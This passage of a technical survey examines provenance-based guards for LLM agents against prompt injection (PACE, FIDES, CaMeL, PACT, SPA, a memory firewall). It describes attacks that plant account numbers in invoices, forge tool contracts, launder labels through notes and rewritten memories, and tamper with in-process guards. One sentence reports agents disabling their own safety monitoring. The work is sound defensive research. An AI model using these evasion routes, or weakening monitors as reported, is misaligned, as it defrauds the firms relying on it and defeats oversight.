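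Suppose a review method gives both versions the same verdict, and an attacker can create a situation in which the second one leaks. A gate that relies only on the verdict must treat both versions alike. If it exempts them from run-time checks, it lets the leak through, so a sound gate has to keep checking both.

The argument holds only if the review method can't tell the versions apart. It doesn't apply if a reviewer reading the instructions notices a crude request for a password, or if the tool's code fixes its output regardless of any secret. But the attacker writes the instructions, and may find a wording that changes what the model does without changing what the reviewer's method detects.

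The PACE guard therefore decides whether to allow each call immediately before it runs, when the actual arguments, the history and the user's request are all available. For example, the model might read account number 9927 in an invoice and request a payment to it.

1. **Freeze the call.** PACE stores the exact arguments, and every later check reads the stored copy. If an argument refers to a file, PACE needs a fixed version of it and otherwise refuses the call, because the file could change between the check and the payment.
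2. **Join it to the provenance graph.** The graph records which values came from which calls. PACE finds 9927 in the result of the email search and links the payment to that entry.
3. **Cut unsafe paths.** A path now runs from an untrusted email through the account number to an irreversible payment. PACE looks for the cheapest set of links whose removal breaks every such path. It can't undo earlier calls, so it can only remove links that belong to the new one.
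4. **Check the effects.** PACE translates the call into concrete effects, such as a transfer to account 9927, and compares them with what the employee's request authorises. Nine checks cover matters such as the target, the budget and whether the permission is still current. The request covers only the supplier's registered account, so the payment fails here as well.
5. **Enforce the decision and record the outcome.** If the rules or the graph have changed since the check, PACE cancels the call. It records a blocked call as not executed, and adds the results of a completed call to the graph. If no result comes back, it records that the call may have taken effect.

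The search in the third step sounds elaborate, but Li and colleagues prove that, when both options are available, it comes down to a simple comparison:

cost of the cut = min(cost of blocking the call, cost of severing every affected argument)

An argument is affected if protected or untrusted data can reach it. PACE may sever an affected argument only if someone can guarantee that the call would have happened whatever the argument contained. Usually nobody can guarantee this when a model chose the call, so in practice PACE blocks most of the calls it flags.

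The proofs cover only the paths in the graph, and they assume complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the guard. The graph does not show when a tool reads an undeclared file or contacts another service, or when the model restates a value in its own words. PACE searches for mechanically re-encoded copies of protected values, but it misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments.

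### What the PACE experiments tested

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. The table gives the results for one model, GPT-5.6-luna. Each figure is the success rate of the most effective group of attacks in that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Setting | No defence | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Office, banking and travel tasks | 100.0% | 8.1% |
| AgentDyn | Tasks in changing environments | 19.5% | 0.0% |
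| ASB | Attacks through prompts, tools and memory | 81.1% | 8.8% |
| WASP | Multi-step web tasks | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm and data theft | 50.5% | 30.8% |
| MCPTox | Poisoned tool descriptions | 86.9% | 2.7% |
| PASB | A personal assistant with memory | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| MSB | Attacks on agents that use MCP | 98.8% | 3.8% |

Across all three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for lowest in another 14. It reduced the share of work completed by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks. In a small further test, attacks that adapted to PACE failed on all 30 targets.

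These attack rates come from a looser configuration of PACE than the one Li and colleagues certified. In the certified design, the final action must break every unsafe path and pass the effect checks. The tested configuration lets some reversible calls through even if they fail the authorisation or budget check, provided they send nothing out and make no lasting changes. It also restores a call that the path check blocked if the effect checks approve it. The restored call still has its unsafe path, so the proof of separation no longer covers it. Finally, the tested configuration applies predefined repairs to a call without checking the result again.

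The ablation, which switches parts of a system off to see what each contributes, suggests why Li and colleagues made the exceptions. They ran every combination of three components on 1,167 cases with one model. On AgentDojo, path cutting alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero, but it also reduced task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect checks alone also stopped every attack and kept completion at 64.6%. On PASB, 31.0% of attacks still succeeded with path cutting alone, while none succeeded with any combination that included the effect checks. The third component, which adjusts how PACE handles calls when they execute, mostly prevented needless refusals. Combined with the effect checks, it cut them from 99.3% to 1.6% on MCPTox.

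Comparing a call with the user's request therefore improved security more than cutting data paths did, although the effect checks also use the origin of some arguments. The complete system was no more secure than some of the smaller combinations. It also completed only 33.3% of the AgentDyn tasks in this subset, compared with 66.7% with no defence, so some workloads may lose more than the three points lost on the full benchmarks.

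None of these figures measures complete mediation, because the test software discarded any defended run in which a required check did not execute. Discarding those runs makes the comparison between defences fair, but a firm could lose money in such a run.

### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

An agent that can't go around the guard may still be able to change it, because many guards are libraries that run inside the agent's own process. Son points out that code in that process can skip the check, replace it with one that always approves, or alter the verdict before anything acts on it, even if the library has no bugs. Hardening the library doesn't help because the agent has the same privileges as the library. Chinaei runs the monitor in a separate process, where the agent can't edit the rules or the provenance record, and Son moves it into the kernel.

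The same protection has to cover everything the guard reads, including its policies, its stored labels and the list of tool servers. It also has to cover standing instruction files, which many agents load at the start of each session. If the agent can write to such a file, a later session can load text from a stranger's email as an instruction from the firm. Agents can also weaken safeguards without an attacker's involvement. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

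Tool contracts are easier to overlook. A contract tells the guard what a tool needs, what it does, how risky it is and what permission it requires. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) studies a gate that uses contracts to plan the most efficient route to the user's goal and shows the model only the next tool on that route. If the task is to summarise an invoice, the model never sees the payment tool. But if someone edits the payment tool's contract so that it describes a tool that needs nothing and produces a summary, the gate treats the payment tool as a shortcut and offers it to the model.

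Forging a tool's requirements and effects together exposed the dangerous tool in every case tested. Changing only its risk rating, or only the permission it required, worked for a quarter of the targets, and never when the tool was off the route to the goal. Which fields matter most depends on how this particular gate works. In a provenance guard, the most important field to protect might be the one that requires an account number to come from a trusted source, or the one that marks the registry's replies as trusted. Changing either would launder a number without changing the data.

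Iyer and Babu's defence, ContractGuard, has three layers. It rejects contracts without a trusted signature, compares the important fields with a protected reference copy, and checks at run time whether a tool's output matches its declared effects. They tried all 256 combinations of changes in their model on each of eight dangerous tools. One tool was legitimately available for its task, so an attack could gain nothing from it. Some change succeeded against each of the other seven when only the first layer or the first two were active. No change succeeded against all three layers, and the gate handled honest contracts as before. The search also exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which missed a contract that kept its trusted signature but had lost its permission requirement.

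The result of zero holds only if nobody has altered the reference copy, which reduces the problem to protecting one file. The result also comes from a simplified simulation. The run-time layer discards undeclared effects after a tool has run. This works for a false entry in the agent's state, but it can't reverse a payment, so real tools also need a sandbox to restrict what they do.

For the accounts agent, a reviewer can list every file and setting that the guard reads and try to change each one from the agent's own account. Every attempt should fail. Only a person with separate credentials should be able to make changes, and after each change the guard should discard any decision it made under the old rules.

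Anderson's last requirement, that the monitor be small enough to verify, is the hardest to meet. Son's kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, which probably makes it larger than the program Anderson judged too big to verify. Zhang lists the runtime, the operating system, the storage, the Python interpreter and the person who approves requests among the things that must work correctly. *Agenra* keeps the decision in a small core with machine-checked proofs, so reviewers can concentrate on its inputs, which are the tool descriptions, the source labels and the lookup rules.

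## Labelling sources, values and tool arguments

Even if no call can avoid the guard and no agent can edit its rules, the guard can still make wrong decisions if its labels are wrong. The builder must choose what carries a label. The coarsest option is one label for the agent's whole context, meaning everything the model has read so far in the conversation. A finer option is a label for each value, such as an account number or the subject line of an email. The guard can then apply one rule to a whole call or a separate rule to each of its arguments.

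The choice matters because ordinary office work mixes trusted and untrusted data in a single tool call. Suppose an employee asks the accounts agent to summarise a supplier's web page of new prices and email the summary to the finance director. The web page should determine the body of the email but not the address.

### Setting the first label

Data should get its first label from the channel it arrives on, because a sender can write anything in a message but usually can't choose the channel. Origin binding means fixing a value's label this way, so that rewriting the value later cannot raise the label. A reply from the registry's server gets the registry's label, while a line presented in an email as a quote from the registry gets the email's label.

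Many firms already have some of the labels they need. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) point out that corporate mail servers mark outside mail as external and that office software attaches confidentiality labels to documents. They suggest giving any unlabelled document the most restrictive label.

One channel can also carry fields that need different labels. A mail server can often authenticate the sender's address, for example, but the sender writes the subject and body. Costa and colleagues therefore let tools label each field separately. In their AgentDojo experiments, though, they marked a field as untrusted only if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. In the banking tasks, this made transaction descriptions untrusted but left amounts and dates trusted.

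One of these tasks asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without opening the description. The guard allowed this because everything the agent had read was labelled trusted. But whoever makes a payment also chooses its amount, so at a real bank an outsider might be able to trigger the change. Builders should label a field according to who can write to it, whether or not a known attack has used it.

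### Why labels spread

A language model writes its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates the probability of each token from everything before it:

p(yᵢ | x, C, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the request, C is the set of documents in the context, and the y's are the tokens of the answer. Any document in C can change any token, even if none of the document's words appear in the answer. The cautious rule therefore joins the labels of everything in the context. This leads to label creep, because each new document can make the context's label more restrictive and nothing the agent reads can relax it.

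Enforcing policies can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. When Costa and colleagues enforced their policies on a simple agent with one label for its context, it completed 37.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% without enforcement.

Permissive labelling tries to undo some of this by dropping the labels of documents that made no difference. Siddiqui and colleagues propose a method that would work as follows if the context held a registry entry and an invoice, and the employee had asked for the supplier's account number:

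1. The model answers from the full context, C, as usual.
2. The program removes the untrusted invoice, leaving a smaller context, C′, and measures how well the model predicts the same answer from C′.
3. If the prediction is nearly as good, the program runs the model again on C′ and returns only the new answer, with the label of C′.

The test in the second step is:

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

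U measures how well the model predicts the answer y, and λ is the loss the builder will tolerate. This estimate of influence can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it. The label on the answer is still correct, because the model never saw the invoice in the run that produced it. If a builder skips the second run to save money and relabels the original answer, the label is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

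The second run takes extra time and sometimes lowers the quality of the answer. The search needs more model calls, and when many labels are incomparable, the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents. The new answer may also differ from the old one. The method can't help if the task needs the untrusted document, such as when the agent has to read the amount on an invoice. In a test on news articles with a small Llama 2 model, the method relaxed the label in 56.7% of the cases where that was possible.

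Asking the model which documents it used takes less compute but worked badly. On synthetic questions with 14 documents each, the larger Llama 2 model identified exactly the right sets of documents 12.7% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the method above. Those models date from 2023 and newer ones would probably do better, but the label would still depend on the model's own report.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted data in variables

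A builder can also prevent label creep by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context. FIDES, the guard by Costa and colleagues, compares the label of each field a tool returns with the label of the context. If the field's label is more restrictive, FIDES stores the field in memory and puts only a variable name in the conversation. The planning model can pass that name to another tool. Before the policy check, FIDES replaces the name with the stored value and its label.

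For the price summary, the steps are:

1. The planner requests the web page. FIDES stores the text in a variable labelled untrusted.
2. The planner asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable with the joined labels of the planner's context and everything the isolated model read.
3. The planner requests an email to the finance director, with the new variable as the body.

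The planner never reads the page, so its context, its decision to send the email and its choice of address all stay trusted. Only the body is untrusted. A policy can require the call and the recipient to be trusted while allowing an untrusted body. An instruction hidden in the page could still make the isolated model write a false or empty summary.

Sometimes the planner needs a variable's contents to choose the next step. It can open the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label. FIDES can limit the harm with the fixed-format answers described earlier. It records each answer's type in the answer's label so that a policy can check the type.

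The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Tasks | One context label, no policy checks | One context label, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of the lost work except in travel, where the policies already allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context. There, the variables only made the tasks harder, and the model sometimes confused their names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

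FIDES's security came from its policy checks. No attack succeeded when they were on. The benchmark had counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues reviewed those cases and found that they were miscounted. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and following instructions in it.

### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading anything

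CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, fixes the whole plan in advance. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a privileged model reads only the user's trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. If a step needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the answer in a variable. Planted text can change that variable's contents but can't add a step to the program.

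A correct plan can still go wrong if it uses a bad value. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that an attacker can influence the quarantined model's answers, so a program that extracts an address from an email may extract the attacker's. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. It calls these tags capabilities, a word that usually refers to permissions in computer security. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short Python function checks the arguments and their tags.

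*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the planner writes the subject and body of a message, and the quarantined model finds the recipient in an untrusted email. Text planted in the email can't change the subject or body. The recipient keeps the email's untrusted label, so a policy can refuse to send the message to that recipient.

The quarantined model's answer needs the labels of everything in the query. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* assumes the attacker may choose that answer using any data in the query. If a query contains both an invoice and the ledger, the answer could reveal a bank balance even though the program asked only for an invoice number, so it must be labelled both untrusted and secret.

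Because the plan is a program, a guard can also check it before any of it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a model of all its possible paths and check rules such as "never send a message to an untrusted recipient". If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and tries to repair the plan. A plan that takes the account number from an invoice would fail the check before the agent opens the invoice. The translation simplifies loops, so the check can also reject safe plans.

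They label constants in the plan as trusted, including any payment account number that the planner makes up. The policy for the accounts agent should require the registry as the source, because a rule that only excludes untrusted sources would allow an invented number.

CaMeL can't handle a request such as "do what this email asks", because the steps are in untrusted text. It also often fails at less open-ended tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, where it blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of harmless tasks. It took 26.6 seconds per run, while the other guards tested took four to six.

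### PACT: a role for each argument

Fan and colleagues start from the purpose of each argument. Their guard, PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts, unrelated to the similarly named PACE), has a contract for every tool that assigns each argument one of six roles:

- **Target:** where the action is directed, such as a recipient, a web address or a bank account.
- **Command:** something the tool will execute.
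- **Credential:** a password or key.
- **Content:** text that the tool only carries, such as the body of an email.
- **Selector:** which object to act on.
- **Control:** a setting that changes the tool's behaviour, such as permission to overwrite a file.

The contract also sets a minimum trust level, τmin, for each argument, and lists forbidden origins, F, and required obligations, R. An obligation is a check that someone still has to carry out, such as confirming a new account. The four trust levels, from highest to lowest, are TRUSTED, USER, TOOL_OUTPUT and EXTERNAL.

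Each value v has a tag ⟨O, τ, B⟩, where O is the set of its origins, τ is its trust level and B is the set of its outstanding obligations. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

Before a call runs, every argument must pass three tests:

τ(v) ≥ τmin  
O(v) ∩ F = ∅  
B(v) ∪ R ⊆ Discharged

Each argument's value must be trusted enough, have no forbidden origin, and have no unmet obligations. If any argument fails, PACT blocks the call unless a trusted procedure has issued a certificate for that exact failure.

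In the price summary, the employee's instructions have the tag ⟨{user}, USER, ∅⟩ and the web page has ⟨{web}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩. The summary depends on both, so its tag is:

merge(⟨{user}, USER, ∅⟩, ⟨{web}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩) = ⟨{user, web}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩

Suppose the email tool's contract requires a recipient with at least USER trust and no web origin, and accepts any body. Neither argument has obligations.

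| Argument | Tag | Contract | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body: the summary | ⟨{user, web}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩ | Content, at least EXTERNAL, no forbidden origins | Passes |
| Recipient: the finance director, named by the employee | ⟨{user}, USER, ∅⟩ | Target, at least USER, web forbidden | Passes |
| Recipient: an address from the web page | ⟨{web}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩ | Target, at least USER, web forbidden | Fails on trust and on origin |

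PACT lets the agent email the summary to the director and blocks the email to the address from the page. A guard that gives the whole call a single label must either block both emails or allow both, because the harmless email and the attack both contain web data.

Fan and colleagues too narrowly describe FIDES and CaMeL as guards of this kind. FIDES can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message, and CaMeL's policies also receive the tags of individual arguments. PACT's more distinctive contribution is a standard set of roles that a builder can apply to any tool.

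The list of origins is useful even when the trust level looks acceptable. If an internal tool reformats text from a web page, the result may get the level TOOL_OUTPUT, but "web" stays in its list of origins. In a controlled test, PACT's security fell from 100% to 80% when it stopped carrying origins from one step to the next.

PACT doesn't check whether permitted content is harmful. The finance director could read in the summary that the supplier has a new bank account, and might believe it. PACT also doesn't stop planted text from causing the model to call a dangerous tool whose arguments all come from trusted sources.

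### What PACT's results show

Fan and colleagues first gave PACT the correct origin of every value. In 17 scenarios that mixed trusted and untrusted data, it allowed every harmless action (100% utility) and blocked every attack (100% security). In a related test of coarser contracts, security stayed at 100%, but utility fell to 58.3% when all of a tool's arguments shared one trust threshold, and to 8.3% when PACT treated the call as a single unit and required full trust.

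On AgentDojo, PACT had to work out the contracts and origins automatically. With the three strongest models, it completed 38.1% to 46.4% of harmless tasks, and all attack tasks failed. Each table cell shows the share of harmless tasks completed, followed by the share of attack tasks that failed.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% / 96.3% | 29.9% / 100% | 38.1% / 100% |
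| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% / 96.3% | 28.9% / 100% | 42.3% / 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% / 88.9% | 30.9% / 100% | 46.4% / 100% |

PACT completed substantially more work than CaMeL, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Its security result is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only 27 attack tasks and the undefended models already resisted 24 to 26 of them, so PACT stopped just one to three more attacks per model. At 95% confidence, stopping all 27 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%.

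On the 20 real tools mentioned earlier, the automatic system got 77.4% of origins and 87.1% of roles right. PACT's guarantee covers a call only if the contracts are right and every provenance tag is either right or too cautious.

The 22.6% error rate combines two kinds of error, so it doesn't measure how many attacks would succeed. Some errors make a value look less trusted than it is, which only blocks legitimate work. The dangerous errors make it look more trusted than it is. Fan and colleagues consider excessive trust in tool outputs the most important remaining weakness, because no later check corrects it.

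An average can also understate the risk. If errors were independent, a payment with three arguments would have all three origins right only 46% of the time. Attackers can also look for the kinds of values that the system gets wrong and use those every time. At 77.4% accuracy, automatic inference can help builders draft labels, but it should not decide by itself where money goes.

### Tracked and inferred origins

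PACT has to infer where values came from because its model reads untrusted text and then retypes values into new tool calls. FIDES and CaMeL don't have to infer this for hidden data, because their planning models pass variables whose labels the program keeps. The planning model can choose which variable to pass, but it can't change the label. This protection ends when a model retypes the value, so the program has to give the retyped value the label of everything that model had read.

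PACT first searches for the value in the user's messages, then in earlier tool outputs. Exact text matching is fast and predictable, but it only shows that a string occurs in a source, not that the source determined how the agent used it. For example, if the employee's request mentions both the finance director's address and the supplier's, and text on the web page leads the model to send the summary to the supplier, PACT still labels the supplier's address USER because it appears in the employee's message. The agent can also break a match by rewording a value.

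If matching and a few fixed rules fail, PACT treats important arguments such as targets as untrusted and uses a language model to classify the rest. The classifier can recognise a paraphrase, but the agent's wording affects its answer, and text written by an attacker might too.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which estimates whether untrusted sources influenced a tool call. It makes this estimate after the run has finished, so it can't stop a payment. It puts a unique marker in text from untrusted sources, then checks later calls for the marker, shared strings and similar meanings. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call with neutral text in place of the source. This can catch a page that changed the agent's choice of tool even though none of the page's words appear in the call.

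In 400 test scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action, NeuroTaint missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was 0.928 out of 1. In ten of the misses, repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory had weakened the evidence. The way an agent rewrites a source can therefore affect whether NeuroTaint detects a flow, even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

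Cai and colleagues report an F1 score of only 0.522 for FIDES, but their version seems to leave out part of the original design. They count FIDES as missing an attack in which a poisoned search result makes the agent call a different tool. Under the original rules, reading that result would make the agent's context untrusted, and the guard would then block any consequential call.

Agent-Sentry, by Sequeira and Iqbal, relies on the agent to label its own tool arguments. It adds fields to each tool in which the model must record where every argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The guard removes these fields before the tool runs. It searches the source texts for values that the model labelled as copied, and a classifier then compares the call with earlier runs. The guard resolves doubtful cases using a list of known values and a language model.

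A model can misreport its sources because it has been hijacked or by mistake. Sequeira and Iqbal assume that the model may be compromised during a run, and they acknowledge that their checks still depend on its report, though less than they otherwise would. They also warn that the final check won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks like a real one but has the attacker's account number, which is the attack the accounts agent faces.

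Agent-Sentry's headline result, 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed, comes from testing its rules on the same runs they were fitted to. With separate runs for fitting and testing, the same design blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs.

| How the guard establishes origin | Used in | What the agent can affect |
|---|---|---|
| The program carries the label with the value | FIDES, CaMeL | Which value it passes, but not the label |
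| Text matching | PACT, NeuroTaint, Agent-Sentry | Whether the wording matches, and which matching string it uses |
| A classifier of origins | PACT | The wording that the classifier reads |
| An estimate of influence | NeuroTaint | The wording, and the record of its reasoning |
| The agent's own report | Agent-Sentry | The report itself |

A guard can safely combine these methods by letting inferred evidence lower a value's trust or send the value for review, but never raise its trust. If text matching finds an account number in an invoice, the guard can mark the number as untrusted even if the agent lists the registry as its source. If matching finds nothing, the number should keep its existing label. Permissive labelling can safely relax a label only because the program reruns the model without the untrusted text.

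The accounts agent can avoid inference for its most important argument, the account number, because its specification already requires the guard to read that number from the registry. The guard ignores any account number the model types itself, even a correct one. For the price summary, the finance director's address can likewise come from the employee's form. The body keeps its untrusted label when the agent sends it or saves a copy in its notes.

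## Keeping labels through files, memory and summaries

An agent that works over several days has to store data, and most storage keeps text without its label, so the data can look more trusted when the agent reads it back than it did before. This write-then-read loop can happen when the agent simply takes notes, even without a clever attacker.

### How a note launders an account number

Girrens and Wang use an example very close to the accounts agent. The user asks the agent to save the details of an invoice on Monday and to pay that invoice on Tuesday. Suppose the guard requires the account number to come from a trusted source, and counts the notes folder as trusted because no outsider can write there.

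1. On Monday, the agent finds the invoice in the mailbox. The guard labels everything in it untrusted, including the account number, 9927.
2. The agent saves a note with the supplier's name, the amount and the number. The guard allows this because saving a note moves no money and sends nothing out. The file tool stores the text and drops the label.
3. On Tuesday, a new conversation starts with an empty context, and the employee asks the agent to pay yesterday's invoice.
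4. The agent reads the note. The guard labels the contents trusted because they came from the notes folder.
5. The agent requests a payment to 9927. The guard finds a trusted number and lets the payment through.

The assumption about the folder is wrong because the agent copies outsiders' text into it, even though outsiders can't write to it directly. Labelling data by its channel works when the data first enters the system. A folder only stores data, so the data shouldn't get its trust level from the folder.

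The accounts agent's specification already protects the account number, but its clause on secrets depends on stored labels. If the agent saves a bank balance from the ledger in a note and the note loses its "secret" label overnight, the guard will let the agent mail the balance to a supplier the next day.

### The same flaw in web applications

Web developers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In an ordinary code injection, a visitor sends a website code disguised as data, and the site runs it at once. Next Generation Security Software's *Second-order Code Injection Attacks* describes a delayed version, in which the site stores the visitor's text and runs it later. A site that checks everything from the browser can still be vulnerable if it trusts everything in its own database.

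Taint trackers had the same problem. Davis and Chen point out in *DBTaint* that a tracker that follows data inside a single program must treat data from other programs, such as a database, as either all tainted or all clean. Treating it all as tainted causes false alarms, while treating it all as clean misses attacks. DBTaint instead stores a taint mark next to each value in the database, so the mark comes back with the value. Developers don't have to change the web application.

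The flaw was also easy to overlook in reviews. Dahse and Holz (2014), in *Static Detection of Second-Order Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*, searched for it by analysing programs' code. They found several critical vulnerabilities that earlier researchers had missed when examining the same applications.

Putting a label next to each value is the right fix for agents too, but it is harder to do. A database normally returns the same string it stored, but a language model often rewrites an agent's memory, so the label has to stay attached even when the wording changes completely.

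### Labels for stored data

To preserve labels through storage, a guard marks whatever a tool may write with the joined labels of everything that influenced the write, and keeps that label on the data when the agent reads it back. The influences include the context in which the model decided to write, because an attacker who hijacks the agent can choose what it saves even if the agent copies none of the attacker's words.

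In FIDES, Costa and colleagues express this with two sets for each tool f. The read set, R(f), contains every stored item that the tool may read, and the write set, W(f), contains every stored item that it may write. If τ(x) is the current label of item x, the label after a call is:

ℓ = ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ⨆ τ(x) for all x in R(f)

FIDES gives ℓ to the tool's result and to every item in W(f).

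On Monday, the accounts agent calls the note tool from a trusted context and passes it text from the invoice. The text is untrusted and public, so the note is labeled untrusted and public. On Tuesday, the tool that opens the note has it in its read set, so the result gets the note's label and the guard blocks the payment.

The new label replaces the old one, which is correct if the tool overwrites the item but can be wrong if the tool adds to it. Suppose the employee types "this supplier prefers payment on Fridays" and the agent appends it to the note that contains 9927. If the note is only in the write set, the join covers only the employee's trusted words, so the whole note becomes trusted, including the number. A tool that may leave old contents in place therefore has to count as reading them.

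Costa and colleagues' guarantee requires the sets to include everything that a tool might touch. An omission drops a label:

| What the builder left out | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An item that the tool writes | The item keeps its old label | The note tool also updates a search index, and a later search returns 9927 as trusted |
| An item that the tool reads | The result lacks that item's label | A supplier lookup consults the notes folder as well as the registry, and returns 9927 as registry data |

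Nothing at run time reveals the mistake, because the guard applies its rules correctly to a wrong label. A builder can avoid omissions by putting the whole disk in both sets, but then a single invoice makes every file untrusted.

A guard can also observe reads and writes instead of relying on declarations. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a system that does this for sensitive data. When one of the agent's processes opens a sensitive file for reading, the kernel marks the process as tainted, and child processes inherit the mark. When a tainted process opens another file for writing, the kernel marks that file too.

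This catches an agent that reads a password, packs it into an archive and uploads the archive, even if each step is permitted. But tools return their output to the agent through a pipe, which passes on the mark as a file would. The agent soon becomes tainted, along with every command it starts for the rest of the session. Blocking everything a tainted process does would stop most work, so an auditor takes a closer look at operations that the system would normally approve.

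The accounts agent needs only a few kinds of storage, so declared sets are practical. Each note can have its own label, stored where the agent can't edit it. If a note arrives without a label, perhaps because someone restored it from an old backup, the guard should treat the note as untrusted and secret.

### Letting the planner see only descriptions

Even if the note has the right label, the planning model still has to decide what to do with it on Tuesday. Ideally, it would decide without opening the note, because opening it would make the model's context untrusted.

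Girrens and Wang's design, SPA, stores each result as a value, a label and a description. The description records the data's format, why the agent ran the step, what the result represents and which request produced it. The planning model writes the description before any tool runs, using only trusted information, so nothing in the invoice can alter it.

On Tuesday, the planning model is told that an invoice's details are in storage, and it writes a complete plan to retrieve them and pay the invoice. A checker then follows the stored labels through the plan. If the payment tool requires trusted data, the checker rejects the plan and the request ends. The planning model doesn't get a second try, so it can't keep adjusting the plan until it passes.

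AgentDojo normally resets the agent after each task, so it can't test storage. Girrens and Wang split its 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests and planted the attacks at the start of each sequence.

| What the planning model sees | Label checks | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Descriptions only | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
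| Descriptions only | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the values had little downside. Without label checks, the agent retrieved a necessary result stored by an earlier request 95.4% of the time. The label checks had a large downside, and they could hardly lower the attack success rate because it was already so low. All three versions write the whole plan before reading any new tool output, which probably stopped most of the attacks. At least two of the attacks counted as successes with label checks on were scoring errors, since SPA had already rejected the plan.

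The test is therefore weak evidence of how much the stored labels help. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that its attacks, which mostly plant instructions in tool outputs, only weakly test delayed poisoning. The two-day invoice example is a case the benchmark barely tests. The attacker there needs only a wrong number, which the stored label would stop but hidden values and a fixed plan would not.

The loss of useful work is better established. About 45% of runs with label checks ended when the checker rejected the plan. SPA requires all of a tool's inputs to meet the same trust level, so one outside value stops a call. Girrens and Wang suggest using separate requirements for each argument, or narrow endorsements, to recover some of the lost work.

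### Memories that a model rewrites

SPA stores results as they arrive, but many agents have a model condense what happened into short memories. This step, called consolidation, can change where a claim seems to come from. In an example from *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a web page recommends resuming a certain workflow, and the agent's memory records this as the user's own way of working. The rewriting can remove suspicious wording that a detector might have caught, while keeping the attacker's chosen workflow.

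Six open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, served as memory writers in the test. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, the laundering rate was between 95.8% and 100%, meaning that nearly all the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. The prompt asked for helpful memories but didn't ask the model to keep track of sources, so a prompt that did might produce lower rates.

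A laundered memory doesn't always lead to a successful attack right away. With Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smaller models, 99.0% of memories were laundered but only 8.3% of attacks succeeded. But the false memories stay in storage, where they may affect a later task or a different planning model.

Xu and colleagues' defence, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, applies a non-amplification rule to each claim in a memory:

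authority(claim) ≤ min authority(sources that support the claim)

The program around the model records each source's level of authority. From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown, external content, trusted tools, user history, confirmed by the user, and the system itself. The model can write "the user confirmed this" in the text of a memory, but it can't change the recorded level.

Before a tool call, the firewall looks for the memories that support the call's arguments. It uses memory identifiers if the call includes them, and otherwise matches details such as account names or web addresses. If several memories match, it uses the trust level of the least trusted one. Reading requires only external authority, but a payment, a password change or any other outside effect requires a user's confirmation for the same target. The accounts agent could therefore include an account number remembered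 from an invoice in an answer to the employee, but could not send money to that account without that confirmation.

With intact labels, no unauthorised high-risk action passed the firewall in any of the tests, and nearly all confirmed actions went ahead. The design of the tests nearly guarantees this result, because the firewall checks for a recorded confirmation, which the harmless actions had and the harmful ones lacked.

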